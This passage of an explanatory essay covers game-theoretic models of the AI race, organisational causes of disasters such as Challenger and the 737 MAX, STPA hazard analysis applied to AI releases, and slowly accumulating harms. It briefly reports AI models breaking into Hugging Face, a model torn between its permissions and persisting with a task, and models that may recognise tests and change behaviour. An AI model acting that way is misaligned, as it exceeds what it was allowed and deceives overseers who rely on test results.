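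Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. They also found that public knowledge of states' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, the two are equally dangerous when decisiveness (m) is 6, which means that a lead equal to a tenth of the performance sacrificed for complete safety gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, public knowledge is safer, because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the corner-cutting by states that discover they are closely matched.

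The paper illustrates the effects with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up the contest. The US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race shows the effect of a small gap that everyone can see. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and reached orbit within four months. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but a few examples chosen to fit a theory can't test it. The missile case also depends on a false belief, whereas in the model a state that lacks information still knows the correct probabilities.

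In both models, each side chooses its safety level once and so cannot respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows with the gap between those capabilities and the threshold.

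Secrecy is dangerous in this set-up. Suppose both firms have an understanding to hold back and one secretly speeds up. If its rival notices at once, the first firm gains little before the rival speeds up too. If its capabilities stay hidden until a product comes out, it can build a large lead first, so it has more to gain from breaking the understanding. Fudenberg and Koh therefore found that a longer delay before rivals notice makes restraint harder to sustain, and they recommend transparency about what firms have built internally.

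Both sets of results can be right. Information about a rival can lead a developer to take more risk in a single, final decision, but less in a long contest where each side can check on the other. Frontier developers have been releasing models every few weeks or months, which resembles the long contest, although they can study each other's products much more easily than each other's unreleased models. If a company came to believe that the next training run would decide the contest, its choice would be more like the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

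### More firms, and a race that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the American National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), found that breaking up a large company could make a race to AGI more dangerous, even though breakups normally help customers. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources, such as staff and computing power, between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of getting to AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival.

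In one model, splitting the industry's fixed total resources among more firms led them to spend more of that total on speed and made AGI, once achieved, more likely to end in doom. Speed lets any firm get the prize sooner, but a firm with rivals can also use it to take the prize from one of them, which is worth a lot to the firm but nothing to the industry as a whole.

In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for firms if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected payoff is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

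A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, doom is a loss of 100 for every firm, and AGI has a 60% chance of ending in doom. A firm with no rivals would not build it, because its expected return would be 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. But if four rivals are going ahead, a fifth firm that stays out can expect −60, since it faces the risk of doom without any chance of the gain. If it joins with a one-in-five chance of winning, it can expect 0.4 × 0.2 × 100 − 60 = −52. Joining is better than staying out unless the firm's entry raises the chance of doom above about 67%. The four rivals can reason the same way about each other.

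Competitive pressure would explain how someone can warn publicly that AGI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it. Someone who thought the risk was small, or who enjoyed the attention, might do the same, but a person under this pressure could be sincere.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. When there are few, extra resources can let them spend more on safety, which lowers the chance of doom. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise that chance. Limiting computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe, although it would still delay AGI.

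Polborn, one of the three, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents a model in which the worst case is a contest between exactly two players. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point it destroys everyone, so the risk to all depends on the least restrained player.

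Adding players makes each one more cautious because a small improvement is less likely to change who wins. The resulting gain in a player's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which gives 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, two is the riskiest number of players if even the one keenest to win would lose more in a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. But if that player values victory more than avoiding catastrophe, a third competitor can increase the risk.

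Polborn's players also don't divide a fixed stock of resources, and they lose nothing but strength by showing restraint. The effect of breaking up or merging AI companies therefore depends on whether a merger would mainly free money for safety or mainly leave two very large companies for whom every small advantage matters. The general idea of a race isn't enough to predict that effect.

As in the assurance game, Polborn found many possible equilibria. Complete recklessness is always one of them, because if a rival has already dropped every restriction, a firm that keeps its own loses strength without making anyone safer. Whether the players can settle on a better outcome depends only on the one that most wants to win, so a careful majority doesn't help if that competitor would break away.

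### Would a worse catastrophe slow the race?

In the two-company game, companies stop racing if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. If second place is again worth nothing and each company loses 100 in a catastrophe, a company facing a careful rival can expect 64 − 0.2 × 100 = 44 by going fast and 47.5 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5 by being careful. Going fast is still slightly better. Once the loss exceeds 110, it becomes stable for both companies to be careful, and above 190, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

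*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, models the competition between the United States and China. Each country can build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or refrain, and if both refrain nothing happens. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the chance of that. A country that builds alone gains on average only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which is the same as q being below W/(W + D). Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country is better off building even if the other refrains. If q is higher, it is an assurance game, in which a country does better to refrain as long as the other does too. For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, the chief executives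 of Anthropic and xAI, have both named probabilities of 10% or more.

How bad losing would be doesn't affect this threshold, because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building. But it does affect how much countries must trust each other to keep an agreement. Suppose the chance of doom is 20%, and doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. If losing is as bad as victory is good, a country should refrain from building when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to refrain. If losing is five times as bad, that likelihood must be at least 71%. So people who stress how terrible it would be to come second are right that an agreement would be fragile, even if they are wrong to call it irrational.

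Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, added differences in strength to a similar model of two states and assumed that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. If the states are almost equally strong and don't consider the catastrophe bad enough, both race. If they consider it worse, they may reach an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. If they consider it extremely bad, both pause voluntarily. When one state is much stronger, it may pause while the weaker one races, because the weaker state sees a small chance to overtake. People seem prone to this as well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play through such a race.

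Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making a potential catastrophe worse doesn't delay the deployment of AGI. Tan models two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy. A player that deploys first suffers the harm of a catastrophe if its own system fails, and a player that waits suffers the same harm if its rival's system fails. The harm therefore cancels out of the decision, leaving only the prize for being first. A worse catastrophe does, however, widen the range of cases in which players deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the "suicide region".

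The disagreement is about whether a developer's own haste adds to the danger. In the two-company game, A's speeding up raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20% or from 20% to 30%, depending on B's speed. If the chance were 30% whatever the companies did, the harm from catastrophe would cancel out exactly as Tan describes, and both would go fast however terrible it was. Tan draws a comparison with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which great harm from catastrophe turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. That model describes players deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's players assume their rival is about to deploy.

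Tan's assumption fits a developer that believes a rival is weeks behind and no safer, but it fits poorly when one developer is clearly ahead, because the leader's decision then largely determines the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is intermediate, either racing or restraint can last. When it is high, there is no equilibrium in which both firms always race, because the leader would rather stop than endanger all its future profits. Faster safety progress also favours restraint, but it doesn't by itself rule out a race, even when it is almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

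All these calculations use the players' own estimates of the risk. If one company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and its competitor puts it at 20%, the two may see different payoffs for the same choices, and experts do disagree by that much.

### One winner, costly safety and shared ruin

In most of these models, the danger depends heavily on how much better it is to come first than second. RAND, an American research organisation, sets out two views of how large this advantage would be for AGI. In the first, AGI spreads as earlier technologies did, and an early lead shrinks as rivals invest and imitate. In the second, AGI might let a leader make its position permanent. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which also raises concerns about a race, lists several ways the winner might fail to take all. Several developers could succeed at nearly the same time, a rival could steal the work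 or discover it independently, or the technology could spread.

So far no AI company has won in this sense. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) departed from the group's earlier scenario of one dominant American company because several seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and the lead changed hands again in November. Rapid overtaking has opposite effects on safety. If first place doesn't last, losing it matters less, which should make companies more careful. But the companies are also close together, which should make them less careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams with full information, safety equals the lead divided by the enmity between teams (s = Δ/e), so halving both leaves safety unchanged.

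Present rankings are also a poor guide to how a company will behave if it expects a final, decisive breakthrough. It will act on the prize it imagines, even if that prize does not exist. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the gain from winning and forget that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If that is correct, some of the danger comes from a mistaken belief, and arguing against that belief could reduce the danger without a treaty or law.

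The models also assume that safety work takes time or resources that could be used to move faster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier. This is hard to dispute for some precautions, since a company that tests a model for another month releases it a month later. Other safety work also improves the product, because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality. It predicts that fierce competition will produce a good deal of safety against many kinds of accident, but that companies will neglect rare catastrophes, whose prevention customers can't see. Some economists have built models in which markets reward safety more generally.

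How much this matters depends on how often the faster company wins. In the two-company game with no reward for second place, a fast company beat a careful one 80% of the time. If it won less than 59% of the time, neither company would gain by rushing while the other was careful, and below about 56%, each would do best to be careful whatever its rival did. A modest change in the advantage of speed can therefore change the kind of game the companies are playing. OpenAI described a conflict in GPT-6.1 Astra between keeping to permissions and persisting with a task, which suggests that at least some of the trade-off is real. Better training might ease that conflict, but a company facing a launch date has to choose among the models it already has.

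Finally, the models assume a catastrophe that ruins every developer, which gives even a selfish company some reason to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates racing caused by ignoring the danger to others from racing caused by the contest for the prize. The first part can be very different when disasters are smaller. If most of the cost falls on the company responsible, through lawsuits or lost customers, that company has more reason to be careful than in the models, and its rivals may even profit from its failure. Tan's shared cost then no longer cancels out, which is why Tan recommends private liability.

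If most of the harm falls on people outside the industry, developers have less reason to be careful than the firms in these theoretical models do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, other frontier developers lost nothing comparable to the shared ruin in the theoretical models, and OpenAI stayed in the race. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms hold back when risk is high, but the firms in their model do so because they could lose their own profits. Harm on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in may never prompt that restraint.

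## The view that organisations and their safety culture cause disasters

In models of an AI race, each company behaves like one person who estimates the danger, compares it with the prize and decides how careful to be. Real companies consist of engineers, managers and committees who each have only some of the relevant information. Researchers who study disasters have often found that nobody weighed the risk that eventually killed people, because everybody had stopped seeing it as a risk. On this view, rivalry causes harm through its effect on an organisation's daily habits, and other pressures, such as a budget that politicians may cut, can cause harm in the same way.

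### How NASA got used to a warning sign

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued in a teleconference against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would fail in the cold. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

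The official investigation of the Challenger disaster found schedule pressure, broken rules and a cover-up, which suggested that managers had knowingly gambled with lives. After years studying the case, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes how engineers tested the damage the first time, thought they understood it, and saw the next launch go well. When the damage came back, a second O-ring held the gas in, and NASA waived its own requirements for the part. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because they have not yet led to harm.

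A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a fault destroys 1 flight in 25 on average, the chance that 24 flights in a row return safely is still 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Challenger's spare O-ring also gave less protection than NASA believed. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes that the failure of the first ring led the spare to fail too, and that confidence in the spare had encouraged the launch.

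Schedule pressure still matters in this account because it shifted the burden of proof. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone urging caution had to show that it was unsafe. The Thiokol engineers had too little data on cold launches to do that. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, adds two other causes: knowledge stayed inside separate groups, and people explained away unwelcome test results.

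If Vaughan is right, some remedies for racing, such as fines, would only partly address the problem. A fine can deter a manager who knowingly trades safety for speed, but it has less effect on one who sincerely believes the next launch is safe. The threat of a fine might still make that manager check more carefully.

The same thing could happen with tests of AI models. Suppose a model ignores a safety instruction in 1 test run out of 200, and its developer investigates, finds no harm and records it as a known issue. The next model ignores it in 1 run out of 100, and testers describe this as broadly in line with the previous model. If the rate keeps doubling, the sixth model will ignore the instruction in 16 runs out of 100, without anyone having decided that this rate was acceptable.

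Barkett and colleagues argue that frontier developers already show the conditions for normalising deviance. Companies are under pressure to release, they treat earlier launches without a catastrophe as evidence of safety, safety researchers' findings may not reach decision-makers, and the companies write and enforce many of their own rules. Barkett and colleagues cite departures of safety researchers and revisions of company safety policies, but concede that these also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. For later work, they propose checking whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest normalised deviance.

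### Drift under pressure

Vaughan explained how people reinterpret warnings, and Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why so many warnings arise. People usually have some freedom in how they do a job, provided they don't bankrupt the company, take on more work than they can manage, or cause an accident. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe operation, which is much harder to see than a financial loss or an exhausting day.

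Layered defences can hide this movement. When a plant has several safeguards, breaking one has no visible effect, so the people who broke it see no reason to stop. Whether one department's shortcut is safe then depends on what other departments have done, which it often doesn't know.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Heavy equipment added by a shipyard, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. A move to a different port, time pressure and the crew's working patterns led to a dangerous docking procedure. People in each department were trying to do their own work cheaply, and none of them could see how these factors combined.

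Rasmussen concluded that if the "root cause" of such an accident had been removed in advance, something else would very likely have set it off later. This conclusion directly challenges root-cause analysis. It is plausible where defences have been decaying for years, but Rasmussen based it on accidents that did happen, and nobody can count the decayed systems in which one timely repair prevented an accident.

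The drift that led to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes began with competition from Airbus. When Airbus announced a more efficient A320, Boeing chose to modify the old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. This was faster and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of simulator training. The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. Barkett and colleagues recount that MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and at each change somebody judged the result acceptable. Two airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push their noses down.

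The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was part of the drift. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on its behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued that the system's good record on a military tanker was enough evidence, although it worked differently on the 737 MAX. Rivalry leads a company to choose less safety in the race models, whereas at Boeing it led to one early choice about the aircraft, after which each further compromise looked small.

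Small cuts to testing add up quickly when a company releases often. An AI developer that shortens its testing by 5% at each release will have cut it by more than half after 14 releases, even if nobody would have agreed to halve it. Safety campaigns can counter this, but Rasmussen warned that they work only while they continue. Extra safety margins also tend to get used up. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the safety limit lies and let them practise working near it. This is hard to do for AI, because nobody can yet say how much testing of a new model is enough.

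### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and the operators faced contradictory readings that their training hadn't prepared them for. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a gloomier conclusion from the accident. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that two properties make such accidents inevitable when they occur together.

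*Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time or slack to recover. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow points out that it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called its accidents "normal", meaning that they come from the nature of the system, however rare they are.

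More safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

An AI agent that reads web pages, writes code and passes work to other agents is complex in Perrow's sense. How tightly coupled it is depends partly on how people use it. An agent whose payments go through immediately is more tightly coupled than one whose payments are held for a day so that people can cancel them.

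Other researchers, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that seemed to do dangerous work with very few accidents. They looked at two American aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. Leaders there treated safety and performance as joint priorities. Staff learned from near misses and from imagined failures, and duplicated important equipment and checks. They could also act on the spot in an emergency, and even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

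Dulac and colleagues doubt that these cases refute Perrow, because the organisations were not both complex and tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart. La Porte and a co-author had themselves written that people in these organisations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". An aircraft carrier in peacetime can also cancel flights in bad weather with little harm to its goals, whereas a company with a product to sell has goals that conflict with safety. In both respects, a frontier developer is much less like a peacetime carrier than like NASA, which flew the shuttle with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

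But Dulac and colleagues also think that Perrow was too pessimistic, because Perrow considered only one remedy, adding spare parts and extra barriers. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. An AI developer that cuts off a test agent's internet access closes one route to harm without adding a complicated new safeguard. (Leveson, the third author, developed a competing theory and so has a stake in finding both sides wanting.)

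The dispute is hard to settle with accident records. An accident can be inevitable in Perrow's sense and still not happen for decades. Roberts counted an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any hazardous organisation still in business would qualify. The research on aircraft carriers may still offer a useful design idea. A junior sailor can stop a landing but can't order one. An AI developer could similarly let any tester pause a release, but require more than one person to agree before speeding one up.

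### Accidents as a loss of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, she describes a controller as a person, a committee or a piece of software that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses each action using its model of the process, which in a person is a belief about what is going on. Control can fail because this model is wrong, feedback is late or missing, the controller makes a poor decision, or a part breaks.

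An explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, happened even though, as Leveson stresses, the protective devices worked as designed. In June 2014 operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. As they warmed it, an unexpected reaction produced gas. An automatic system shut an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the chimney that burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, so the reactor exploded. Everyone had believed the reaction was impossible because tests had once shown the catalyst to be harmless in these conditions. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests.

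Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, which a hypothetical company could apply to the release of an AI model as follows.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first decides which losses the company must prevent, such as serious harm to people outside it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. For example, an agent able to break into computers has access to outsiders' systems, and nothing would stop it in time. This state could last for months without harming anyone.

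**Control structure.** The analyst then draws who controls whom, and what each controller learns in return. In a diagram, control actions would run down the page and feedback would run up it:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Management | Sets reporting duties, orders a delay | The company's safety report |
| Management | Safety team and release | Sets deadlines, approves or stops a release | The safety team's summary |
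| Safety team | Testers | Chooses tests and pass marks | Test results |
| Testers | Model under test | Set tasks, limit its access, shut it down | The model's answers and actions |

**Unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analyst looks for circumstances in which it would create a hazard. There are four basic ways this can happen. For management's order to stop a release, they are:

- Management doesn't give the order, although the agent can break into outside systems.
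- Management gives the order when it does harm, for example by blocking an update that would fix a dangerous older model.
- Management gives the order too late, after customers have connected the agent to their networks.
- Management lifts the order too soon, before anyone has tested the repair.

Finally, the analyst asks why a sensible person might do each of these things. The first is that management doesn't stop a dangerous release. Suppose company policy requires full testing of every new model. The testers run every required test on a model that can write code but can't reach the internet, and they record the results correctly. The safety team accurately reports that the model passed. A product team then connects the model to a web browser. Under the policy this is a new feature rather than a new model, so nobody has to test the model again. Management approves the release, and the regulator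 receives a truthful report on time.

The hazard now exists even though no test failed, no software malfunctioned and everyone followed the rules. Management's belief was out of date because the system on sale had changed since the testers examined it, much as Shell's catalyst had. The company could require new tests whenever a model gains access to a new tool, and make the product team report such changes to the safety team.

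An analyst could also add "tools change after testing" to a fault tree, once somebody had thought of it. STPA helps people think of it by making them ask, at every link in the diagram, how a controller's belief could be wrong. It can also represent time pressure as part of a feedback loop. Suppose management sets a short deadline and the safety team removes some tests to meet it. Management hears that the model passed every test, but not that some tests were removed, so the deadline looks reasonable and management sets the next one in the same way.

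### Does the method find more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts list how each component could fail and what would follow. They trained 21 students and divided them into three groups. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and a device that warns pilots of collisions. The students had to identify safety requirements for the software.

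| | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all requirements reported | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of the types of requirement covered | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

STPA produced nearly twice as many requirements as fault trees and took about a third more time. Compared with FMEA, it produced 36% more requirements and took 23% more time. These results come from nine group sessions with beginners. Finding more requirements also isn't necessarily better, since missing one important requirement could matter more than finding ten others.

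Leveson reports a comparison of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant that used experienced engineers and a real accident. HAZOP, a standard method in the chemical industry, looks for deviations from normal operation. A HAZOP team examined the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions, but missed a flaw in the control of a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, working for less than half the time and knowing nothing of the fire, found its causes. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single accident at one plant.

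Japan's space agency also tried STPA on an uncrewed spacecraft. According to slides by Kim, STPA found everything that a fault tree had found, plus problems in design and software. But Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results. STPA therefore probably finds some hazards that fault trees miss, at least in systems with a lot of software, but its advantage over other methods is less certain. None of these comparisons measured whether organisations that use STPA have fewer accidents.

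There is even less evidence for AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published scenario about controlling an AI system and found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also noted that frontier companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but don't detail a structured way of finding hazards. However, such an analysis can't make managers act on what it finds, and *Challenger* flew even though the Thiokol engineers had already found the hazard.

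### Old lessons and new problems

Kroll and colleagues argue that the AI industry is repeating mistakes that other industries have already paid for. They draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters:

| Lesson | Earlier case | Version in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations misjudge risk | Knowledge about maintenance was scattered at Three Mile Island | Developers treat good benchmark scores as proof of safety |
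| Incentives favour growth | Boeing suppressed safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Rush becomes permanent | The US Navy cut safety work on the submarine *Scorpion*, which later sank | Companies let others build on unfinished test versions |
| Bad news doesn't travel | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test revealed a weakness, and later collapsed | Companies pass findings about harm to lawyers and publicists |
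| Safe parts can make an unsafe system | Chernobyl's operators said they had followed procedure | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Blame moves to the operator | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after the Uber crash | The person checking an AI system's work answers for its errors |

Kroll and colleagues warn against assuming that an AI company can simply install a better safety culture. Culture grows out of an organisation's history, its incentives and who holds power in it. For example, a company might appoint an official critic, but experiments have found that devil's advocates have little effect when colleagues regard their dissent as a formality. A critic needs independence, access to information and real influence over decisions.

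The paper's most hopeful example is the "error budget" used by large internet companies, an agreed amount of time for which a service may be down. When engineers have used it up, they delay new features. Executives can overrule them, but the company makes that deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards. This works because leaders commit themselves before a particular launch is at stake. It would be harder to do the same for catastrophic AI risks. Outages are frequent, easy to measure and expensive for the company itself, whereas a developer may get no measurable warning of a catastrophe, and most of the harm could fall on other people.

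Kroll and colleagues also reject existential-risk framings of AI. They think it is a mistake to treat AI as so alien that safety has to start from scratch, and they object to discussing disasters caused by AI itself or by hypothetical future inventions, especially when this distracts from how harm arises in real systems. They want AI safety to focus on current harms, which fall disproportionately on marginalised people.

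Someone who expects advanced AI to pose new problems can accept all six lessons and still disagree with this. Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which would corrupt the feedback that every controller above it relies on. Leveson's method can accommodate this possibility in principle, since it covers deliberate as well as accidental causes. But including a deceptive model in a diagram doesn't show testers whether the model they are testing is deceptive.

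Warning signs may also be harder to recognise in AI. Barkett and colleagues note that engineers could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal for such models. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that everybody agrees an aircraft that could crash is unsafe, but people agree less about what counts as unsafe for AI, so analysts have to adapt STPA before using it.

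Nothing in safety science limits how large a loss can be. Analysts choose the losses in the first step of an STPA, and they could include human extinction. Kroll and colleagues' objection to existential-risk framings therefore depends on a separate judgement about which dangers are speculative and which deserve attention. Their insistence on real systems is more convincing at the second step, because nobody can draw an accurate control structure for a technology, a company and a regulator that don't exist yet.

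The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI developers can learn from disasters. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because investigators could study each accident and change the rules before the next one. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI failure might leave nobody able to recover or work out what happened. If so, developers would have to learn from near misses, as researchers on high-reliability organisations recommend. NASA failed to do this each time a shuttle returned with a damaged O-ring.

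## The view that harm can build up without any accident

Some harm builds up without any failure or near miss for an organisation to notice and learn from, because every AI system does its job and the people using it have good reasons for what they do.

Suppose 20 companies in one trade can each replace their trainees with an AI system. Each company that does so gains 10, but fewer people then learn the trade, which makes experienced staff harder to hire and costs each of the 20 companies 1. Replacing its trainees leaves a company 9 better off whatever the others do, yet if all 20 do it, each gains 10 and loses 20. Nearly all the cost of each decision is an externality, because it falls on the other 19 companies. If one company then changed its mind, everyone's loss would only fall from 20 to 19.

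These are the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but the loss comes slowly, as experienced staff retire, rather than through a catastrophe that affects all the rivals. The companies then have fewer people who could do the work themselves or check the AI system's work, so they depend on it more and have even less reason to train new staff.

### A trial that finds nothing

Suppose an AI assistant has a billion users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year, perhaps by encouraging an eating disorder. That is 10,000 people a year. If the developer first tests the assistant on 5,000 people for a year, it can expect 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05 cases, and there is a 95% chance that it will see none. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, it would need to test the assistant on about 300,000 people for a year.

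Even then, somebody would have to recognise the case. If 1 in 1,000 users would develop an eating disorder each year without the assistant, the assistant raises the total among its users from 1,000,000 to 1,010,000. Researchers comparing users with similar non-users would need about 160 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A doctor who treats one of the 10,000 extra patients can't tell that patient from the other million.

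Collections of AI incidents would probably miss the harm too. The AI Incident Database covers cases with an alleged "harm or near harm event", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD's monitor also accepts a "series of events", which leaves room for slow harm, but its cases come from clusters of news articles, and journalists usually write about something that has happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) drew on two databases that define an incident as a single event, one of which also requires the event to be sudden, and concluded that cumulative harms were unlikely to appear in either.

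*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, acknowledges the same bias. Growing dependence on a chatbot, for example, rarely produces an event that anyone reports. The study also recorded only one main failure per incident, the one closest to the harm, so its totals can't show how often a deadline or a business model contributed.

### Doctors working without their AI

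Finding diffuse harm usually requires choosing an outcome in advance and counting it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI and found one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the procedure. They included only colonoscopies done without the system, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after, and measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

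The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 patients in the second group, 39 more than they did. If doctors missed those 39, nobody can say which patients they were. The AI was switched off during these procedures, so an investigator looking for a malfunction would have nothing to examine.

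The study shows that detection fell after the AI arrived, but not that the AI caused the fall. Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed to workload. The number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good quarter will tend to do less well in the next one.

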